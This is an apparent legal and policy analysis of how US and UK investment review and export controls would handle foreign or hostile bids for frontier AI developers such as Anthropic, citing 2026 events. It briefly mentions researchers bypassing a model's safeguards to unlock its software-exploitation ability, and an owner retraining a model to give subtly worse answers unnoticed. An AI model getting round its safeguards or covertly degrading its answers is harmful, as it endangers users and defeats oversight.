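A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

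### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. He required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

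Press reports linked the letter to a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This could have given users access to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies Amazon as the company that gave the warning. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned off both models for everyone.

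Commerce often uses such "is informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. It has sent them for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

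On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the requirement to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Could the letter have triggered mandatory filing?

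For those 18 days, a foreign investor in Anthropic may have had a duty to file with CFIUS. This is an inference from the export and investment rules. Mayer Brown's analysis of the letter does not mention CFIUS. The reasoning is:

1. Lutnick relied partly on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. CFIUS counts emerging technologies controlled under that section as critical technologies.
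3. Anthropic needed a license to give the models to any foreign person, so it would have needed one for any foreign buyer.

The duty would have applied to purchases of control and to the smaller stakes that CFIUS can review, unless the buyer was an exempt allied investor. The partial release on June 26 would have changed little, because a buyer not on the approved list would still have needed a license.

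The second step is the weakest. Commerce normally controls emerging technologies by adding them to its public list, whereas Lutnick wrote privately to one company and gave the models no list number. CFIUS could have decided that such a letter did not make the models a critical technology. Lutnick's other legal basis, a rule about exports that might serve foreign military intelligence, would not have been enough by itself. That rule restricts certain uses and users of a product, and CFIUS's definition of critical technology does not include products merely because such a restriction applies to them.

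The letter may also have gone beyond the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's prompt is probably not an export. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has long treated remote use of cloud software as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on many of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to the essay, this reply would probably fail, because the rules do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert might work out its source code. One of Anthropic's customers made a case similar to the essay's in a lawsuit filed on June 23.

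These doubts matter less for a takeover than for ordinary users. A buyer of the whole company could obtain the model weights, and according to the same essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. An investor's lawyers would therefore probably have advised filing, since the penalties for not filing are large.

The requirement had little practical effect because it ended before the 30-day waiting period for a mandatory filing could have passed. But the episode suggests that Commerce could create a filing duty almost immediately. Because these letters are confidential, a foreign bidder might not know that its target had received one.

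### The controls in force in December 2026

The table shows how the controls on leading models have changed. The last column is an inference from the filing rules, not a published CFIUS position.

| Period | Control | Did it make models a critical technology? |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 to May 12, 2025 | Certain model weights are on the export control list | Probably |
| May 13, 2025, to November 18, 2026 | The weights stay on the list, but Commerce does not enforce the control | Unclear |
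| June 12 to June 30, 2026 | Anthropic needs a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Probably, for Anthropic |
| Since November 19, 2026 | No list entry for model weights | No |

There is no public sign that another letter is in force, although a private one could exist. So a foreign purchase of a frontier developer does not require a filing just because the developer trains powerful models.

The developer may have other critical technologies. For instance, a developer that designs its own advanced AI chips works with technology still on the export control list. The duty to file would then depend on the buyer's country. The November rule requires licenses for exports of advanced chips and related technology to Singapore, among other places, so a Singaporean buyer might have to file when a British one would not. This would not apply to a developer that only buys its chips. A buyer partly owned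 by a foreign government might also have to file under the separate rule for such investors.

The government could bring back controls on models. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could give them a temporary entry on the export control list, which would be a firmer basis for mandatory filing than a private letter. Kessler, referring to developers that do not follow a June executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The administration has since drawn up a more detailed framework but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework concerns the release of models, so it would not replace a review of who owns the developer.

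Because the weights are not listed, a foreign company that bought an American developer could generally have them sent abroad without an export license, unless the recipient or the intended use fell under some other restriction. This would help the President make the second finding Section 721 requires, that other laws are not adequate to deal with the threat. Commerce can stop a transfer with a letter, as it did in June, and a bidder could cite that power to argue that existing law is adequate. But Commerce would have to act before anyone copied the weights, and courts cannot review the President's finding.

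### Personal data and government contracts

Even if a developer's models are not a critical technology, its data could bring a minority stake under review. People tell chatbots about their health and money, so a developer with millions of American users would probably count as holding sensitive personal data.

A separate Justice Department rule, in effect since April 2025, restricts or prohibits some investments that involve both Americans' sensitive data and people or companies in China, Russia and certain other countries (Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues, 2025, *M&A in the AI Era*). A Chinese investor in an AI developer could therefore face restrictions from the Justice Department as well as from CFIUS.

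Classified contracts make a deal more sensitive, though they do not create a duty to file. Kirkland & Ellis point out that the Treasury's guidance mentions government contracts as a reason to submit a full notice instead of a short declaration. In the Qualcomm case, CFIUS worried that the government would lose its only supplier for some classified work. A developer whose models are used by the armed forces or intelligence agencies could raise the same concern, though it would be weaker if those users could easily switch to a competitor. Kirkland & Ellis have seen more agreements in which buyers promise to continue supplying the government and the Pentagon monitors compliance.

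CFIUS has also improved its own ability to assess technology. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine what a target's technology can do, how easily someone could transfer it and what a foreign buyer would learn. For an AI developer, ease of transfer would probably be a major concern, since model weights are much easier to move than a chip factory. Kirkland & Ellis expects AI infrastructure, including data centers, to receive disproportionate attention.

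### China and allied investors under the America First Investment Policy

The buyer's nationality would probably matter more than how the law classifies the models. On February 21, 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum directing CFIUS to restrict investment in strategic sectors from "foreign adversary" countries, including China. CFIUS is also to make investment easier for allies and partners, provided that they keep a verifiable distance from those adversaries. Barlow and colleagues read the memorandum as a sign of tighter limits on Chinese involvement in AI.

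The memorandum did not amend Section 721, but it is a good indication of how officials will use their discretion. It also directs them to stop using complex and open-ended mitigation agreements for investors from adversary countries, so a Chinese buyer of a frontier developer would have little chance of getting approval by accepting years of monitoring.

The Treasury announced a fast-track pilot for allied investors in May 2025. It has since proposed a Known Investor Program that may simplify filing for some investors that often deal with CFIUS, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Such a program would help a pension fund that regularly buys small stakes more than it would help a company trying to take over a frontier developer. An allied bidder could also fail to show enough distance from China. CFIUS cited Broadcom's relationships with unnamed foreign entities even though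 the company was based in a friendly country.

The filing figures are consistent with the policy but do not show its effect. In 2025, Chinese investors accounted for eight of the 166 reviewed transactions involving critical technology companies, down from 16 the year before. Buyers from Japan, France, Israel, Germany and the United Kingdom accounted for the most. Chinese investors may be avoiding sensitive American companies because they expect a refusal. The figures also cannot show how CFIUS would treat an allied investor's purchase of a leading AI developer, since no such case is public.

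### The British definition of AI

The British rules name AI directly. Regulations made under the NSI Act in 2021 define it as technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to do three things in pursuit of a specific objective:

- perceive its environment through data
- interpret data with automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions

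This definition covers most modern AI systems, but the duty to notify is narrower. It applies to companies that research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. It would not apply to a company that uses AI only to recommend films.

A frontier developer would almost certainly fall within it. General-purpose models can analyze images and find flaws in software, and developers often test and train them for such work. A developer could argue that it does not build its models for any of the listed purposes, but failing to notify on that basis would be risky, because a purchase completed without the required approval is void.

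The planned exclusion of "off-the-shelf" AI is unlikely to change this, because a frontier developer makes the systems that other companies buy. Even if a developer fell outside the definition, a minister could still call in its acquisition for review.

The NSI Act can also apply to a developer based elsewhere if it does business in the United Kingdom or supplies customers there. The duty to notify applies to a foreign company only if it carries out the listed work in the United Kingdom. A bid for an American developer with a research laboratory in London could therefore need both British approval and CFIUS clearance.

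### A developer based abroad

CFIUS could normally review the purchase of a foreign developer that has an American subsidiary or a research office in San Francisco. A developer that owns and runs an American data center also has a business there, but one that only rents computing power from an American cloud company may be just a customer. CFIUS probably could not review the purchase of a foreign company that only sells its services to Americans over the internet. But CFIUS makes the initial decision about its own jurisdiction, so a buyer could not safely rely on these distinctions.

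The President could then block the purchase of the American part, as Obama did with Aixtron. The Aixtron order also covered the German parent's assets that were used for the American business. Similar wording might cover a copy of the weights on an American server used to serve American customers. But the developer would probably have the same weights on servers in its own country, and the buyer could get them there. An order would damage the deal more if the developer depended on its American researchers or customers.

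The 2025 weights rule would have given the United States more power over foreign developers, because it covered some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. That control ended when the list entry was removed.

But the November 2026 rule could make it hard for a Chinese owner to keep a foreign developer running. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far less than a frontier developer needs. The rule also applies when an existing data center starts serving such a company.

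If a Chinese company bought a French AI developer, the data centers that the developer used could need American licenses to continue serving it, even if they were all in Europe. The Commerce Department would decide each application individually, so refusal would not be automatic. The threat of losing access to chips might deter a buyer that wanted to train new models, but it would not block the purchase itself. It would do little to deter a buyer that mainly wanted the existing weights, because the buyer could copy them to computers it already had in China.

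## How a hostile bid for a frontier AI developer would probably be handled

A foreign company that wanted to take over a leading AI developer against its board's wishes would need enough votes to replace the board. A bidder could not buy those votes at Anthropic or OpenAI, so a hostile bid for either would probably fail before CFIUS had to act. CFIUS would matter more if the target had ordinary shares, or if the large developers lost the protections that keep those votes from being bought.

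### Developers that a bidder cannot outvote

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the listing, describes two special classes of stock that carry power but no right to profits:

- Class T stock belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors.
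- Class F stock is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

The public can buy only Class A shares in Anthropic. A bidder that bought all of them would have 49.9% of the general vote and no say over most of the board. New shares cannot dilute the founders' share, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Buying out Amazon and Google would not help either, because their non-voting stock turns into Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, and those votes would count toward the same 49.9%.

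The bidder would instead have to persuade the trust's directors as well as the founders, because under Delaware law a board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but a bid that both groups supported would hardly be hostile. An outsider would have a better chance if the founders fell out. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, many of which the bidder might own.

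Price is another barrier. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) put Anthropic's target value at $1.4 trillion, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. With a 30% premium, a buyer would have to pay almost $2 trillion, about 17 times what Broadcom offered for Qualcomm.

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so a bidder cannot buy them on the open market. Porcaro notes that a nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the stock but appoints every director. In February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Its board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Musk could not appeal to them over the board's decision.

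At the time, OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Musk's offer put a public price on that control, which made it harder to give up cheaply. The nonprofit kept control, although OpenAI attributed this to talks with civic leaders and two state attorneys general, not to the bid. The case is good evidence of how well a nonprofit can resist a takeover, but it shows little about CFIUS because Musk is an American citizen.

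Some other large developers are also protected against hostile bids. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a class of founders' shares with ten votes each. Microsoft, which trains its own models, has only one class of stock, but a bidder would need trillions of dollars to buy the company.

Such defenses can appear quickly. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The following month, the company asked shareholders to approve them for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic gained its strongest protection against a hostile vote shortly before going public.

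The defenses can also disappear. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then decide most general votes, although the trust would still elect most directors. A developer might give up some of its defenses to attract an investor if it ran out of money for computing power.

### A bid for a developer with ordinary shares

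Suppose a listed American developer has one class of stock, trains models near the frontier and is worth $200 billion. A foreign company offers shareholders $260 billion and nominates candidates for five of the nine board seats. The annual meeting is 90 days away.

The bidder needs those seats because the board can adopt a "poison pill". This is a plan that lets every other shareholder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set level, such as 15%. It makes buying control on the open market ruinously expensive, but a new board can cancel it. A plausible timeline is:

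| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bidder publishes its offer and names its candidates |
| 10 | The board rejects the offer, adopts a poison pill and sends CFIUS a notice |
| 20 | CFIUS starts its review and issues an interim order |
| 65 | The review ends and an investigation begins |
| 90 | Original date of the shareholder vote |
| 110 | The investigation ends, unless CFIUS takes 15 extra days |
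| 125 | The President's deadline, or day 140 with the extra days |

The developer's board can file a notice with CFIUS without the bidder, as Qualcomm's board did in 2018, 12 weeks after Broadcom's offer. The developer's board would probably file sooner, because its lawyers could use the Qualcomm documents as a model. If the board delayed, CFIUS could open the case itself.

Filing also carries risks for the board. An interim order can stop it from accepting a better offer from the same bidder, and CFIUS may ask awkward questions about the company's security and existing foreign investors.

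Without an interim order from CFIUS, the shareholders in this example would vote 35 days before the President's deadline. CFIUS would almost certainly issue one to postpone the vote and forbid the board to sign a merger agreement. It has stronger legal authority to do this than it had against Broadcom, because the 2018 reform expressly allowed it to suspend a proposed deal during a review.

CFIUS could require the bidder to give notice before taking any step toward moving its legal home to the United States, as it did in 2018. It would also have good reason to bar the developer from giving the bidder model weights, training code or unpublished research, even in friendly talks.

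CFIUS would examine who owns and finances the bidder, whether another government could pressure it, and what the bidder would gain from the developer. It would also ask where the weights are, who can copy them, and which government agencies use the models. The developer can answer most of the technical questions, and it has an incentive to emphasize the dangers as long as it opposes the bid.

The strictest realistic mitigation is a proxy agreement, which would give the foreign owner profits but no control or technical information and keep the model weights on American servers. This would be hard to design during a hostile bid, because the bidder does not know the developer's systems and the board has no reason to help. A financial investor might pay $260 billion on those terms, but a company that wanted to combine the models with its own products probably would not.

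Most bidders would withdraw once CFIUS told them it planned to recommend a block. The delay from the review alone might defeat some bids, since banks will not hold $260 billion of financing open indefinitely. If a bidder refused to withdraw, the President could prohibit the takeover and disqualify its candidates for the board, as Trump did in the Qualcomm case. If CFIUS cleared the bid, the developer's shareholders would still have to vote for it.

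### Approval with a golden share

The government could also approve a takeover but take a permanent role in the company, as it did when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Trump, who had opposed the deal during his campaign, let it go ahead in June 2025, five months after President Biden blocked it.

O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025) describes the terms of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. Some were ordinary security measures, such as citizenship requirements for directors and managers. But Nippon Steel also had to commit to investing $11 billion by 2028 and give the government a "golden share". The share lets the government appoint an independent director and lets the President veto certain decisions, including cutting the promised investment and moving production or jobs abroad.

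O'Melveny argues that some of these terms go beyond national security, the only ground on which CFIUS may act. The companies had little chance to resist, because courts do not review the merits of such decisions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*, it was unclear whether the government would use a golden share again.

For an AI developer, the President might want a veto over moving model weights or research teams abroad, closing American data centers, or selling access in certain countries. An investment commitment could require the buyer to build computing capacity in the United States. These terms would appeal to an administration that wants foreign money without losing influence over AI.

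A golden share would work less well for model weights than for steel. Officials would notice if Nippon Steel broke its promise by moving a blast furnace to Japan, but a veto over exporting weights would not help them detect a secret copy. The government would still need technical controls, such as requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them.

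The U.S. Steel case is also weak evidence about hostile bids, because the company's board had agreed to the sale and worked with Nippon Steel for 18 months to save the deal. A target that opposed a bid would urge the government to block it.

### Three different bidders

The bidder's identity would probably affect the outcome more than the target's technology would. In the table, "control" includes approval with a golden share or other conditions. The percentages are rough judgments, because no past cases are similar enough to these bids to calculate a rate from.

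| Bidder | Closest precedent | Likely outcome | Chance of gaining control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund with Chinese state money | Lattice | Withdrawal or a block | Below 2% |
| A company from an allied country | Qualcomm | A freeze, then withdrawal or a negotiated deal | About 20% |
| A Gulf sovereign fund | None among the blocked chip deals | Refusal of control, but perhaps a passive stake | About 10% |

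The President blocked the takeover of Lattice Semiconductor because Chinese state money was behind it, even though the buyer had an agreed offer, American managers and an American address. A hostile bidder with similar funding would have a harder case for acquiring a frontier AI developer. Current policy also points toward refusal, since the law firm Morrison Foerster expects that CFIUS may reject Chinese investments in sensitive sectors by default.

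This is the easiest of the three outcomes to predict, because the precedents, current policy and the sensitivity of the technology all support the same prediction. The main uncertainty is political. O'Melveny advises companies to consider whether the government might use a CFIUS review as leverage in trade talks, and a president who wanted a large agreement with China could in theory offer approval as part of it. But giving up a frontier developer would be an extraordinary concession. The estimate does not cover a bid from a fund in which Chinese investors held only a small, passive share, because that outcome would be harder to predict.

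For a bidder from an allied country, the closest precedent is Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm, because Broadcom was also from a friendly country. That case suggests that CFIUS would halt the shareholder vote, but not necessarily that the President would block the bid. The Treasury's main objection was that Broadcom would cut research. A bidder that planned to spend more on research than the current owners would not raise that concern, but it could still raise others, such as close business ties to China.

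Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel suggests that a bidder from an allied country might succeed, but only if it can turn the hostile bid into an agreed one. Politics would also matter, and O'Melveny suggests considering whether the target is in a swing state, has a unionized workforce or belongs to an industry that the administration wants to promote. A bid for an AI developer in San Francisco would probably face less opposition from unions and swing-state politicians than the bid for U.S. Steel did, but AI is central to the administration's industrial policy.

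A mostly American-owned company from an allied country could also try to avoid the review by moving its legal home to the United States before bidding, which Broadcom attempted too late. The 20% estimate assumes the bidder is still foreign when it makes its offer.

For a bid by a Gulf sovereign fund, the deals that CFIUS cleared are more useful precedents than the blocked chip deals, none of which involved a Gulf buyer. Between 2009 and 2012, an Abu Dhabi state fund acquired American chipmaker AMD's factories, which became GlobalFoundries. In 2015, CFIUS cleared GlobalFoundries to buy IBM's chip business, which supplied the Pentagon. A Gulf government can therefore own sensitive American chip factories if the United States trusts it and the conditions are strict enough.

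Opposition in Congress could still stop a bid that CFIUS has approved. In 2006, CFIUS cleared DP World, a port company owned by the government of Dubai, to take over terminals at several American ports. Members of both parties in Congress objected so strongly that DP World sold the terminals to an American buyer. A Gulf government's hostile bid for a frontier AI developer could easily provoke a similar reaction.

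The fund would also have to show that it keeps its distance from China, which is difficult for a government that trades with both China and the United States. It would have a much better chance with a passive stake. MoFo notes that current policy supports foreign investments that bring no governance rights, influence over management or access to private technical information. Gulf state funds already own so many shares in American AI developers that a small additional purchase would attract little attention. The estimate for a controlling stake is uncertain because the GlobalFoundries and DP World cases suggest different outcomes, and neither involved a hostile bid.

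### Why closing matters more for weights than for chips

A chip factory is slow to copy, even for its owner, but a trained model is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in less than half an hour.

A government can protect weights much better before a takeover closes than afterward. Britain took 16 months to order the sale of Newport Wafer Fab and still achieved much of what it wanted, because the factory stayed in Wales. If a foreign owner had an AI developer's weights for 16 months, the government could not tell from a forced sale whether the owner had kept a copy. Access limits like those in the Emcore order would help only from the day the President signed the order imposing them.

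Due diligence, the buyer's inspection of a company before a purchase, is dangerous for the same reason. In a friendly deal, it usually begins before the companies file with CFIUS. A bidder would not normally receive the model weights, but it might learn about training methods, failed experiments and planned models. Since weights are no longer on the export control list, the law would not generally require a license to share this information either, unless another restriction applied.

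A hostile bidder is less likely than a friendly one to get the target's technical information before the merger closes, because the target's board refuses to open its files. Broadcom had to base its offer for Qualcomm largely on public information. The risk grows if the board starts negotiating or shareholders elect the bidder's candidates as directors. New directors could give the bidder technical information before closing, so CFIUS would have to suspend the election as well as the purchase.

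A late forced sale would still do some good. The former owner would no longer receive new models or learn how the developer trained them, and any copy it had taken would lose much of its value within a year or two because developers replace their leading models often. Serving a stolen model to millions of users would also take many advanced chips, and American export controls limit how many a Chinese company can buy. But a few copies running on modest hardware could be enough for some harmful uses, such as finding software flaws.

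A developer's researchers can leave if they dislike the new owner, so a hostile bidder may pay for a team that then leaves. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. A bidder facing a similar threat would probably lower its offer or give up.

Anthropic gives its employees special voting stock, which they lose if they join a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This stock carries no economic rights, so the prospect of losing it would do little to keep them.

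Staff departures could help or harm national security. If the researchers joined other American companies, the country would keep their skills even after a foreign takeover. But Section 721 covers purchases of businesses, so a foreign bidder whose offer was blocked could still hire the target's best researchers, and the block might even encourage it to try.

### When the government distrusts the developer

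The Treasury wanted to protect Qualcomm partly because the Pentagon trusted and relied on it. The government's relationship with an AI developer could be much worse, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology from their own systems and from work that contractors do for them.

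The litigation is unfinished. In August, a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. But challenges to an exclusion under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, where a divided panel ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

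The majority's reasoning in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) would help CFIUS oppose a foreign owner. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from performing some tasks for government users. The Pentagon could therefore treat the developer's power over the model's behavior as a security risk. Officials could easily argue that this risk would be greater under a foreign owner than an American one. A new owner could retrain a model to refuse certain requests or to give subtly worse answers, and users might not notice.

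However, the designation weakens the Treasury's argument from the Qualcomm case, where it worried that the Pentagon would lose a supplier. It could not easily say the same about a developer whose products the Pentagon had already banned. The bidder might even promise to remove the restrictions that caused the dispute, and some officials could then prefer the foreign owner to the existing management.

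That preference would probably not be enough to win approval. In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly required a license for any foreigner to use Anthropic's newest models. An administration that feared foreign access to those models would be reluctant to let a foreign company own them, however badly the administration and Anthropic got along.

The government would be more likely to use the bid to gain power over the developer. It could delay its decision while it negotiated with both sides, or ask for a golden share. Porcaro also suggests that it could try to seize Anthropic's two controlling classes of stock. The structure that protects Anthropic from a hostile bidder puts control of the company in these very few shares. Because they carry no economic rights, the government might have to pay much less for them than the company is worth. Porcaro considers a seizure unlikely in the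 near future, and shareholders would surely sue.

A board facing a hostile bid would have to decide whether to ask CFIUS for help. Asking would invite a hostile government to examine its business, but if the board waited, the bidder might present its case to CFIUS first. Filing early would still usually be better, since CFIUS can start a review without the board.

### The best case for clearance

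An allied bidder would have the strongest case if the developer were close to the frontier but not leading it. Suppose a Japanese company bids for an American developer that cannot afford its next generation of data centers. Several American rivals have better models, and no government agency depends on the developer. The bidder promises to keep the weights and research in the United States, spend $50 billion on American data centers, accept a proxy agreement and give the government a golden share.

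Blocking this bid could leave the United States worse off, because the developer might collapse and its researchers might move abroad. Approving it with a golden share would give the government more power over the developer than it has over most American-owned rivals. Presidents rarely block foreign takeovers, and this administration wants investment from allies. It has already approved a controversial Japanese takeover on similar terms.

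This argument is strong enough that the government would not be certain to block the bid. Its weakest point is the comparison with U.S. Steel. If the government regretted approving a steel takeover, it could recover the mills by ordering a sale, but by the time it ordered the sale of an AI developer, the model weights might already be abroad. Officials would therefore want strong evidence that the conditions worked before they let the deal close. They would need the developer's cooperation to test its systems, so clearance is most plausible after its board has dropped its opposition and begun helping the bidder.
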